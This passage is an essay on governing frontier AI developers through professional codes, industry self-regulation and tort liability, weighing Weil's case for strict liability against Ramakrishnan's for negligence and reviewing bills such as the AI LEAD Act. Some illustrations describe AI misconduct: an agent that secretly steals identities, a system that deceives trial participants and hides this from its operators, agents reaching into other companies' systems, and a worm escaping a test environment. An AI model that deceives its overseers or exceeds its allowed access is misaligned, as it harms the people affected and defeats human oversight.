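Medicine, the standard example of a self-governing profession, owes a good deal of its development to the courts as well as to conscience. In the mid-1800s, perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write, and some surgeons wiped their noses and then probed open wounds with bare hands. Patients sued in unprecedented numbers. Sharma traces doctors' campaign for licences and longer training to those lawsuits and to the public's low opinion of the field.

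### What AI developers lack

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) compared AI development with medicine. By then at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many of these resembled those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt doubted that they would work as well in AI development as in medicine.

Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe patients loyalty. A private AI developer has no equivalent of the patient, and its staff answer to shareholders. Medicine has also had a long time to work out what a good doctor does. The American Medical Association wrote its first code in 1847 and has revised it since. Some of the biggest changes in medical ethics followed scandals. The codes for computing were short and theoretical by comparison. Hospitals have ethics committees and review boards that turn principles into everyday rules, whereas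 AI developers had to work out for themselves what "fairness" required. The main computing societies, the ACM and the IEEE, could at most expel a member.

Some of this is now out of date. Frontier developers' safety frameworks give engineers much more specific guidance than a word like "fairness" does, and the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 now impose duties on the companies. But neither law requires engineers to hold a licence, so expulsion from a professional body is still a weak threat.

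Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems first, while Sharma would require a licence for anyone who builds commercial AI. Either scheme would need a rule for who counts as an AI engineer in a team that may include programmers, statisticians and biologists in several countries. Mittelstadt also warned that a focus on individual ethics can distract from what companies do. A licensed engineer could refuse to sign off a model, but would have no say over how much time the company sets aside to test it.

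### Does reading a code change anything?

Even without licences, a code might influence people by reminding them what is right. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant imagined starting work as a lead developer and responded to 11 short dilemmas, most based on questions programmers had posted online. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that the company's culture rested on the ACM code and showed them a short version of it. They told the others only that the company had strong ethical standards.

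Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among students or professionals. In one dilemma, a developer could copy data onto a personal hard drive to continue working at home, or stay late at the office. Among the professionals, 84% chose to stay late in both the group that had seen the code and the group that hadn't.

Participants made hypothetical choices with nothing at stake. Both groups also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code added to that message. With about 50 professionals in each group, it could easily have missed an effect of ten percentage points.

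One dilemma in the same study resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. None of the 19 students who recognized the story said they would write such software, and the students who didn't mention it were significantly more willing to. A case that people remember might influence their decisions more than a list of principles, though students who follow the news may also differ in other ways.

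Enforcement also seems to matter. In a meta-analysis of workplace codes of conduct that Mittelstadt cites, the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but codes did have an effect when organizations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

### How a custom becomes a legal standard

Courts can give a norm legal force even if the people who wrote it did not. Its force depends on whether the court applies ordinary negligence or the special rule for professionals.

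The leading American case on ordinary negligence is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). A storm sank coal barges that two tugs were towing up the east coast. Radio stations had broadcast warnings, but the tugs had no working receivers. Most tug owners didn't supply them, so the owner had followed the custom of the trade. The court still held the owner liable. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the decision depended on how the cost of a radio compared with that of the lost cargo. Industry custom is evidence of reasonable care, but a court may find a whole industry careless.

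Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary AI standards may already carry legal weight. No company has to adopt the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, but a court could treat it as evidence of what a reasonable developer would do.

Professional custom largely decides a malpractice case. The jury determines whether the defendant departed from customary practice, usually with the help of expert witnesses, and may not consider whether the custom itself was reasonable. According to *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024), this standard is not inherently higher or lower than ordinary care, since a profession may expect more or less of its members than a jury would. The standard also allows for minority schools of thought.

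Suppose every frontier developer uses automated questions to test whether its models will help with biological weapons, and a model that passes then helps someone make a pathogen. If a few biologists could have found the danger in two weeks, a jury applying ordinary negligence could find the developer careless, even though it did what all its rivals did. Under the malpractice rule, the developer would probably win. If most developers had brought in biologists, one that hadn't would risk liability under either rule.

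The malpractice rule would also allow the disagreement between Alder and Birch, the imaginary developers that put the risk from nearly identical models at 1% and 10%, since each might belong to a respectable school of thought. Allowing such disagreement makes sense in surgery, where patients need treatment even if doctors disagree about the best method. It is harder to defend when millions of strangers bear the risk, because the most permissive respectable school would in effect set the limit for everyone.

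Choi thinks courts should reserve the malpractice rule for work that relies on judgement because the science is uncertain, sometimes goes badly even when done competently, and is essential to society. Having a licence or a code of ethics is neither necessary nor sufficient to qualify. Choi has argued that ordinary software development qualifies, but finds AI a harder case. Building a model still takes some guesswork and can end badly. But experts may come to agree on standard methods, which juries could then use to judge developers, and in 2024 Choi did not think AI had become essential.

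Choi recommends strict liability for now and compares AI with early aviation. In 1938 the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, classed flying as an ultrahazardous activity, partly because few people depended on it. More people and businesses depend on AI now than in 2024, so that part of the argument has weakened. The uncertainty and danger remain, so on Choi's test AI would be closer to qualifying for the malpractice rule. Sharma would welcome that, because the rule protects careful engineers from juries judging with hindsight. But for testing and containment, ordinary negligence looks better than malpractice, since it lets a court find that the whole industry has fallen behind.

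### Chemicals and nuclear power

Companies can also police each other through a trade body. The American chemical industry tried this after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted the Responsible Care programme and required every member to take part.

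The programme's codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies chose their own targets and assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox noted in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

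King and Lenox studied the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants reported to the Environmental Protection Agency between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Dirtier companies were more likely to join the programme. After it began, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. In a stricter test that followed individual firms over time, King and Lenox found no significant difference in how fast members and non-members improved relative to their sectors. They were therefore cautious about saying that the programme slowed members' improvement, but they found no sign that it sped it up.

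The firms that joined may have been those that found it hardest to cut pollution, which would make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. A company joins as a whole, so pressure on its plant in New Jersey can also bring its plant in Louisiana into the programme. They used such pressure to estimate membership's effect on plants that had not themselves prompted the decision to join. Membership did not reduce pollution on average. In several versions of the analysis, it raised toxic air pollution relative to plant size by 7% to 9%, while the average plant was cutting its own by about 6% a year.

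The programme seems to have done better on accidents, possibly because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that the programme improved members' safety record. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found that outside certification, which became compulsory for members in 2005, had no statistically significant effect on accidents.

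Responsible Care did help the industry's image. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that after it began, an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others. King and Lenox had warned that while fishermen who agree to limit their catch have to protect the fish, a trade association can protect its members just by improving their public image.

Supporters of self-regulation usually point to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American utilities founded it on the advice of a presidential panel after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). It has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*), and its inspectors include experienced plant operators who know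 where to look for problems.

INPO can also turn to a federal regulator. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote a book about INPO, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Rees also noted that the industry had few companies and that regulation reduced competition between them.

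Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, offers a rival explanation: the plants in effect insure one another under the Price-Anderson Act, and a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. It is hard to tell which explanation is right. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries almost every firm tends to join such a programme at once, leaving no outsiders to compare with. Serious nuclear accidents are also too rare for a good record to prove much.

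| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier developers under the White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks a member | The member itself | Inspectors from INPO | An auditor the company hires |
| What a laggard risks | Gentle pressure and offers of help | A report to a regulator that can close the plant, and perhaps trouble getting insurance | Embarrassment |
| Competition between members | Normal for a private industry | Weak | Intense |
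| Can a company stay out? | Yes | Yes, in theory | Yes |

King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation needs "informed outsiders", people outside the industry group who understand a company well enough to judge it. The nuclear case suggests that someone must also be able to punish a company that gets a bad report, and that it helps if members gain little by undercutting one another and would lose a lot by leaving. AI developers share a reputation, but so did the chemical companies, and that wasn't enough to make their self-regulation work.

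In April 2026, several nuclear startups were balking at joining INPO, Camacho (2026) reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*.

### Letting AI companies regulate each other

Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, proposes a way to make membership in a self-regulatory body compulsory. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Brokers must join to trade securities. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA and has final authority over its rules.

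For AI, Thomas would give this role to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that included every major frontier developer except xAI in April 2026. For example, if a new model scored above a set level on the Forum's test for biological risks, the developer would have to run further tests and submit the results. If they were inadequate, the Forum could block the release. If the developer released the model anyway, the Forum could suspend it and impose a fine.

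The Forum cannot do any of this today. Congress would have to make membership compulsory for companies above some level of computing power, revenue or research spending, and let the Forum fine members, suspend their models and, in extreme cases, bar them from operating. It would also have to create an agency with the final say over rules and penalties, because the US Constitution limits how much public power Congress can give to private bodies. The statute would have to protect members from the antitrust claims they could face for agreeing on such rules among themselves. So despite the title, the proposal is a safety statute whose details the industry helps to write.

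Industry self-regulation has advantages. The people who best understand frontier models work for the companies, and an industry body funded by members' fees could pay market salaries, which a government agency can't. It could also revise a safety test much faster than Congress could.

Minor changes to FINRA's rules take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Thomas wants a similar fast track for updates to AI tests. But if the Forum relaxed a test by mistake, a developer could publish a model's weights within those 60 days, and nobody could recall the copies. It would be safer to let the Forum tighten a test immediately but make it wait for approval before relaxing one.

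An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, each with a seat on the board. Thomas admits that this concentrates power and wants strong independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to step in. But a dozen companies are easier to watch than the thousands of brokers among whom Bernard Madoff hid his fraud. Thomas is less worried about incumbents shutting out newcomers, since a frontier model already costs billions of dollars and compliance would add little. Still, members could choose tests that suit their own models and disadvantage a rival's, and this would not show up in the cost of compliance. The Forum could also do little about a foreign developer that stayed out of the American market.

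### What professional norms could secure now

Until a legislature creates licences or a body like this, professional norms can help mainly with work that engineers control themselves. Of the five duties, keeping agents out of other people's systems is the most promising for such norms, because the engineers who set up a test environment usually decide what it connects to. An engineer who knows how OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face may check those connections more carefully, much as the students who remembered the Volkswagen case refused to write cheating software. But norms won't secure the whole duty if containment needs money that managers won't spend.

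Norms can also improve tests, since an evaluator may be ashamed to sign sloppy work, but they can't give the evaluator more time to test. Norms can encourage staff to report problems to colleagues and managers. Telling outsiders is much riskier, because the company can dismiss an engineer who does so and no professional body can protect their career. Care for users depends partly on engineers and partly on what executives want the product to do.

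Professional norms are least effective at securing the duty to hold back a dangerous model, because executives make that decision and the company can give the work to someone else if an engineer refuses to take part.

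## Liability as a deterrent

Executives who can overrule a safety engineer still have to obey a court that orders their company to pay damages. The business that gained from a rushed launch pays, even if many people shared the decision and each of them feels little guilt.

AI developers already face this threat because everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes this duty to anyone it foreseeably puts at risk, with or without a contract. The paper gives a hypothetical example in which researchers ask a new model to write a sophisticated computer worm to test its capabilities. The worm escapes from the test environment and damages millions of machines. The machines' owners could sue the developer for careless containment,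 even without an AI statute.

### How damages induce care

Suppose a developer's model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and a $40 million precaution would cut that chance to 0.1%. Expected harm would fall by $90 million, from $100 million to $10 million, so the precaution is well worth its cost.

Under strict liability, a developer pays for any harm its model causes. If a precaution would cut its expected payments from $100 million to $10 million, the developer will buy it as long as it costs less than $90 million. The court does not have to judge whether the precaution was sensible.

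Under negligence, the court does have to judge that. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. This precaution costs $40 million and prevents $90 million in expected harm, so a developer that skips it is negligent and expects to pay $100 million. If the developer buys the precaution, it owes nothing even if the accident happens, so it buys the precaution under this rule too.

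Under strict liability the developer bears the $10 million of expected harm that remains, while under negligence the victims do. This can affect whether the developer releases the model at all. If the model would earn a profit of $5 million after the cost of the precaution, a strictly liable developer would hold it back, while a developer liable only for negligence would release it. In theory, strict liability controls both how carefully people do something (what economists call their care level) and how much of it they do (their activity level).

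### When the developer can't pay

These calculations assume that the developer could pay $10 billion. A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages a court could award, and the part it can't pay gives it no additional reason to be careful.

| What the developer can pay | Saving from the precaution under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Does it spend the $40 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
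| $2 billion | $18 million | $20 million | No, under either rule |
| $4.2 billion | $37.8 million | $42 million | Only under negligence |
| $10 billion | $90 million | $100 million | Yes, under both rules |

Under strict liability, the precaution cuts a developer's chance of losing its entire $2 billion from 1% to 0.1%, which lowers its expected liability by $18 million. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing, so its expected liability falls by $20 million.

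That advantage matters only for developers that can pay between $4 billion and about $4.4 billion. It would matter more if the precaution removed less of the risk. If the precaution just halved the chance of disaster, to 0.5%, it would be worth buying under strict liability only for developers that could pay more than $8 billion, but the threshold under negligence would stay at $4 billion.

The example assumes that the developer knows both probabilities, cares only about its average profit and has no insurance. It also assumes that customers don't react to accidents, every victim sues, lawsuits cost nothing and courts make no mistakes. Some of these assumptions make liability look like a stronger deterrent than it is. If victims could expect to win only 30% of the time, even a developer with $10 billion would save just $27 million under strict liability or $30 million under negligence by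 taking the precaution, so it would skip it. Other assumptions make liability look weaker than it is, since executives may fear for their jobs long before damages use up the company's money.

Google or Meta could survive a $10 billion judgment, but no company could pay for a disaster that cost trillions. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026) describes a developer with $5 billion that might cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety regimes. The last three columns below show the developer's safety spending plus the damages it would expect to pay.

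| Regime | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total under strict liability | Total under negligence, if courts accept the advanced regime | Total under negligence, if courts demand the comprehensive regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

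Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to go beyond the basic regime. The totals support this if courts accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, because it is then the developer's cheapest choice. But the public needs the comprehensive regime, which costs another $150 million and reduces expected harm from $1 billion to $200 million. If courts required that regime, a judgment-proof developer would do better to be negligent and fall back on the basic one, so a stricter standard of care can lead to less care.

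### Shavell's four factors

Steven Shavell, the economist who compared law with morality, asked in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) when society should control a risk by letting victims sue and when it should make rules in advance. His answer depends on four factors.

The case for liability is stronger when companies know more about the risk than officials do, because liability leaves the choice of precautions to the companies. Frontier AI companies have an unusually large advantage in knowledge, since they have most of the experts and all the unreleased models. Officials may still know more about some dangers, such as which terrorist groups are looking for help with a weapon.

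The case for regulation is stronger when companies couldn't pay for the harm they might cause. A regulator can order a developer with $2 billion to buy a $40 million precaution and, if the developer refuses, can fine it before any accident happens.

Regulation also has an advantage over liability when a company is unlikely to be sued because the harm is spread thinly across many people, takes years to appear or has no obvious cause. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a criminal uses an AI system to steal your bank password, you may never learn that AI was involved.

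Liability is usually cheaper to administer than inspection, because courts act only after someone gets hurt, while inspectors have to visit careful companies as well as careless ones. That advantage is smaller for frontier AI than for an activity such as driving, because there are only a few developers to inspect and a lawsuit over a major accident could last for years.

Shavell concluded that neither liability nor regulation is enough alone for most serious risks, and that using both often makes sense. Similarly, Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation for frontier AI if they had to choose one, but they also want tort law because it adapts case by case and because an industry would find it harder to influence courts in fifty states than a single agency. The two can also strengthen each other, since courts treat the breach of a safety rule as powerful evidence of negligence.

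### Weil's case for putting liability at the centre

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil gives liability a much larger role in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He observes that developers create risks for other people without paying for them. The usual remedy in economics is to make them pay, either in advance or after harm occurs. Taxing carbon dioxide in advance makes sense because each tonne does roughly the same damage and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular tonne. With AI, it is hard to estimate in advance how much risk a model adds, but victims can often trace harm to a particular system, so Weil prefers to make developers pay afterwards.

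Liability doesn't require people to agree about how dangerous AI is. Weil (2025) notes in *The case for AI liability* that legislators who disagree about the risk may write rules that are far too strict or far too lax. Under liability, a developer whose models turn out to be harmless pays nothing.

Weil wants strict liability because courts ask rather narrow questions about negligence. If an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to ask AI developers only whether they used well-established safety techniques. Since nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, that standard would give developers little reason to invent better techniques. A strictly liable developer would profit from any new precaution that cost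 less than the harm it prevented.

Weil would have courts charge developers for near misses, because some disasters would be too large for any company to pay for. In a hypothetical case, an AI system running a clinical trial tricks people into taking part and hides this from its operators. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury decides that deploying such a deceptive system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, or $2 billion of expected harm. It therefore awards each participant $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. The company then pays for the catastrophic risk before a catastrophe can bankrupt it or stop the courts from working.

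American courts would have to change how they award punitive damages to allow this. They normally award them only for malice or recklessness, and Weil accepts that either would be hard to prove in most AI cases. In 2003 the Supreme Court also indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the awards in Weil's example are 200 times the compensation.

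The scheme also depends on near misses happening often enough. If only one in ten deployments this dangerous led to a lawsuit, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for $2 billion of risk. A jury could make up for the nine without lawsuits by multiplying the $2 billion award by ten, but $20 billion would bankrupt many companies, which is the problem the scheme was meant to avoid. Weil concedes that liability works poorly if near misses are unlikely, or if the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents do little to prevent catastrophes.

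A sceptic might ask how a jury could know that the chance was 0.2%. Weil answers that any policy on AI risk relies on such an estimate, even if only implicitly, and that jurors would at least have seen how one system failed. That is true, but the punitive damages depend heavily on the estimate. At 0.02%, they would have been $200 million instead of $2 billion.

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, considers some lawsuits against AI companies clearly warranted, but thinks it may be too early to rely heavily on tort law as the main way to regulate AI. In *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that safety practices are still changing, that judges may lack the expertise to assess them, and that companies could face dozens of different state laws. Weil replies that strict liability largely avoids these problems because it sets no required practices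 that could vary by state and doesn't require courts to decide what a careful developer would have done.

### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm their models do but collect only part of the benefit. For example, good answers about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine help many people but earn the chatbot's developer little, and occasionally someone will use one to hurt themselves. If the developer had to pay each time, it might train the chatbot to refuse far more often than it should. Under negligence, it would pay only if giving the information was unreasonable.

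Weil would deal with uncompensated benefits through subsidies, such as grants and tax credits. Ramakrishnan answers that a grant wouldn't affect whether the company lets its chatbot answer the medicine question, because the company would keep the grant either way. The government would have to subsidize particular kinds of answer, which seems impractical. Ramakrishnan has the better argument on everyday uses like this one.

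Weil's position is stronger if strict liability covers only abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan objects that someone would have to decide which capabilities count. A model that can attack a power grid by itself surely would count, but it is less clear whether one that finds flaws in sophisticated software, or in simple software, would. Courts could only draw the line by weighing risks against benefits, as they already do in negligence cases. Releasing a model that is good at hacking might be the responsible choice once criminals have similar tools, because it would help defenders find flaws first.

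They also disagree about a developer that took every known precaution and still released a model that did something terrible. Weil says negligence law has "no purchase" here, because no court can name a precaution the developer missed. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by saying its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The defendants all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

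This reply is probably convincing for a model that encourages suicide, but less so for one that helps millions of people and has a small chance of causing a catastrophe. The court in *Lance* was discussing a drug that nobody should take, but a jury might well decide that releasing such a useful model was reasonable.

### Why a company might prefer not to know

Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability but warns that liability of any kind can discourage companies from investigating their own risks. If a developer studies whether its model helps people to make weapons, plaintiffs might later use the report to prove that the model caused an attack, or that executives knew of the danger. Proof that they knew can lead to punitive damages. The developer could also use the study to show that it had been careful, but its lawyers may decide that it is safer not to have a report at all.

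The same incentive can affect how a developer releases a model. If customers use the model on the developer's servers, the developer can keep logs, which may show who used it to attack a hospital. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run a copy in private, and the victims may never find out which model the attacker used. Publishing the weights can therefore protect the developer better from lawsuits, even though it is the riskier kind of release. Under negligence, a court could at least treat the choice to publish as careless. Ramakrishnan points out that strict liability does not offset the incentive in this way.

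Weil could answer that strict liability gives a developer reason to look for dangers, because it must pay for the harm they cause whether or not it knew about them. That holds when the source of the harm is obvious, as when a worm escapes from a developer's test environment and the developer gains nothing by having stayed ignorant. But when victims would need the developer's own research to prove what hurt them, the developer can save money by not doing that research. This may be true of many of the least understood AI risks.

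Liability can also make a company in financial trouble more reckless. Suppose a developer has $3 billion and expects to lose a $5 billion lawsuit, which would leave its owners with nothing. If it rushes out a dangerous new model that has a 20% chance of earning $6 billion, the owners have a 20% chance of keeping $4 billion after damages. If the gamble fails, it could cause a second disaster, but the owners would have nothing more to lose. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. Ramakrishnan fears that a developer in this position would race even faster to build superhuman AI.

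Legislatures could reduce some of these problems. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to look for harms or disclose them, and personal liability for directors who never hired independent evaluators before a catastrophe. But Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate risks and to give independent parties the power to check that they do it properly.

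Weil thinks regulators would have at least as much trouble. They would have to estimate the same risks earlier and with less information, and a company that had met their requirements would have little reason to do more. For companies that underestimate their risks, Weil would add compulsory insurance. Both scholars see a role for liability and regulation. Weil accepts that some risks call for direct regulation, perhaps including the publication of powerful models' weights, and Ramakrishnan wants tort law to continue alongside regulation. They disagree mainly about which to rely on more. For catastrophic risks, Ramakrishnan's case for regulation seems stronger, because liability gives developers too little reason to look for dangers that could cause more damage than they can pay for.

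### Evidence from other fields

Pollution offers some of the best evidence that companies respond to liability. In 1998 a US Supreme Court decision made it harder, in some parts of the country, to hold parent companies liable for their subsidiaries' cleanup costs. In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Pat Akey and Ian Appel compared the subsidiaries affected by the decision with others. They found that toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at the affected subsidiaries, apparently because they invested less in pollution control and not because they produced more. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Judson Boomhower found that small oil and gas producers' environmental records improved substantially after a Texas rule made it harder for producers to escape liability through bankruptcy.

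The evidence from medicine is less clear. Active-duty members of the US armed forces can't sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals, but their families can. *Defensive Medicine* (2019), by Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber, used this difference and the closure of some base hospitals to study the effect of immunity from suit. Immunity reduced spending on hospital care by about 5% with no measurable harm to patients, which suggests that some of what doctors do for fear of lawsuits is wasted. But *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), by Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black, found that after five states capped damages for pain and suffering, preventable complications in their hospitals gradually became more common than in states without new caps.

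Studies of drivers have also produced conflicting results. Under no-fault insurance, injured drivers claim from their own insurers and are less able to sue whoever hit them. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) estimated from 1970 to 1998 data for all fifty states and the District of Columbia that no-fault laws raised traffic deaths by about 6%. David Loughran, in a 2001 study for the research organization RAND, found no significant effect on accident rates.

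Sometimes less liability goes with fewer accidents. In 1994 Congress protected the makers of small aircraft from most lawsuits over planes more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), found that a plane became less likely to crash once it passed that age. They attribute this to pilots and owners taking more care when they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. This effect matters less when AI harms strangers, who often can't protect themselves.

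Liability can also drive useful products off the market. Ramakrishnan cites findings that vaccine research flourished and new vaccines appeared after Congress shielded manufacturers from lawsuits. But Ramakrishnan also cites evidence that people suing carmakers have uncovered defects that led to recalls, and studies in which bad publicity from litigation deterred companies more than damages did.

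The pollution studies are probably the best guide to how AI developers would respond to liability, since they concern businesses that put strangers at risk. They suggest that such businesses take less care when they can avoid paying for the harm they cause, as the theory predicts. But all these studies concern harms that happen often enough to be counted, so they can't show whether liability prevents a disaster that has never happened.

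### Bills that would change the rules

California's AB 316, passed in 2025, stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped to design would go further. It would make a developer liable for an AI agent's conduct if that conduct would have been a tort for a human, and if neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. For example, a user might tell an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent might secretly steal people's identities. The user would have done nothing wrong, and the victims might be unable to name a precaution that the developer missed, but the developer would still be liable. The bill was before the state senate's judiciary committee in June 2025.

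The main U.S. federal proposal is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would let people sue a developer in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken express promise. A developer would also be strictly liable for selling or distributing a defective and unreasonably dangerous system. Covered harms include financial loss and severe emotional distress, which negligence law often leaves out. Developers could not use their terms of service to waive these rights.

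The bill also has an unusual provision that lets the victim claim the same damages from the business that deployed the system if the developer is insolvent or out of reach. This would give businesses a reason to check whether their AI supplier is careful and could pay damages. However, the strict liability rule requires a sale or distribution, so it might not cover an agent that escaped during an internal test.

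Two more senators cosponsored the AI LEAD Act in March 2026, according to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk, but the bill has been in the Judiciary Committee since the day it was introduced (WTFVote's *AI LEAD Act* records no later action). If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a template that any state legislature could adopt, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, including events that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure or sicken at least 500, or damage more than $1 billion of property. Victims could claim the whole loss from any frontier developer that contributed to the model, and that developer could then seek a share from the others. A developer that published its model's weights would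 remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

This would spare victims having to prove negligence. But it covers only the harms that developers are least likely to be able to pay for, and it includes neither compulsory insurance nor Weil's damages for near misses. A developer with $2 billion would still not take the $40 million precaution.

Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, would have protected developers from liability for disasters of about this size. Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that the bill covered the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of more than $1 billion, including harm from chemical and biological weapons. According to the synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a developer would have been protected only if it had not caused the harm intentionally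 or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

OpenAI said the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported a rival, SB 3261, that would make developers liable for certain harms to children. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that proving intent in a case about AI would be very hard. The recklessness test would also give developers a reason not to look for risks, since a developer is usually reckless only if it knew about a serious risk and ignored it. Skipping the study would then protect the company by leaving no evidence of the danger or that the company knew about it.

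The Illinois Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, and the official record shows no action since. In July the governor signed a different bill, SB 315, which requires safety frameworks and yearly independent audits (ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026)). OpenAI endorsed SB 315 too, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

The European Union has gone furthest in changing the general rules. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, without proving negligence, though they must still show that the product was defective. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove. Member states have until 9 December 2026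 to bring their laws into line, and the directive covers products that companies put on the market after that date.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company couldn't use it after an AI agent broke into its servers. A developer may also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the product's defect at the time of release, although member states can restrict that defence. The rules will therefore help injured users more than they help with new and poorly understood risks.

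### What existing liability secures

Liability already supports the duty of care for users more than it supports other safety duties, at least where a chatbot contributes to someone's physical injury or death. The victim is easy to identify, the company can pay, and bad publicity hurts the company. Some companies have already settled lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. Protection against purely emotional harm is weaker. Ramakrishnan describes a chatbot that talks to a child in a highly sexualized way and causes severe distress. Ordinary negligence law may offer the child no remedy, because it recognizes a duty to avoid emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. California has filled part of this gap by letting people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots.

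Liability partly supports the duty to keep agents out of other people's systems. A break-in that destroys data could lead to an expensive lawsuit. But if an agent only looks around, and the owner has to spend money finding out what happened, tort law may again offer no remedy. The owner would need to rely on a computer crime statute, such as the one cited in the class action against OpenAI. The owner would also have to find out who was responsible.

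Liability gives developers a reason to run the tests that a jury would expect, because skipping one could look careless after an accident. It gives them less reason to run an unfamiliar test that might reveal something alarming. It probably does more harm than good to incident reporting at present, because victims can learn from a disclosure whom to sue, while a company that keeps quiet may never face a claim.

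Liability gives the least support to the duty to hold back a dangerous model. Fear of damages might stop a developer from releasing a model likely to cause a few billion dollars of harm, since the developer could expect to pay for it. Once the harm exceeds what the developer can pay, further harm adds nothing to the deterrent.

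## Settling disputes over AI harm and broken promises

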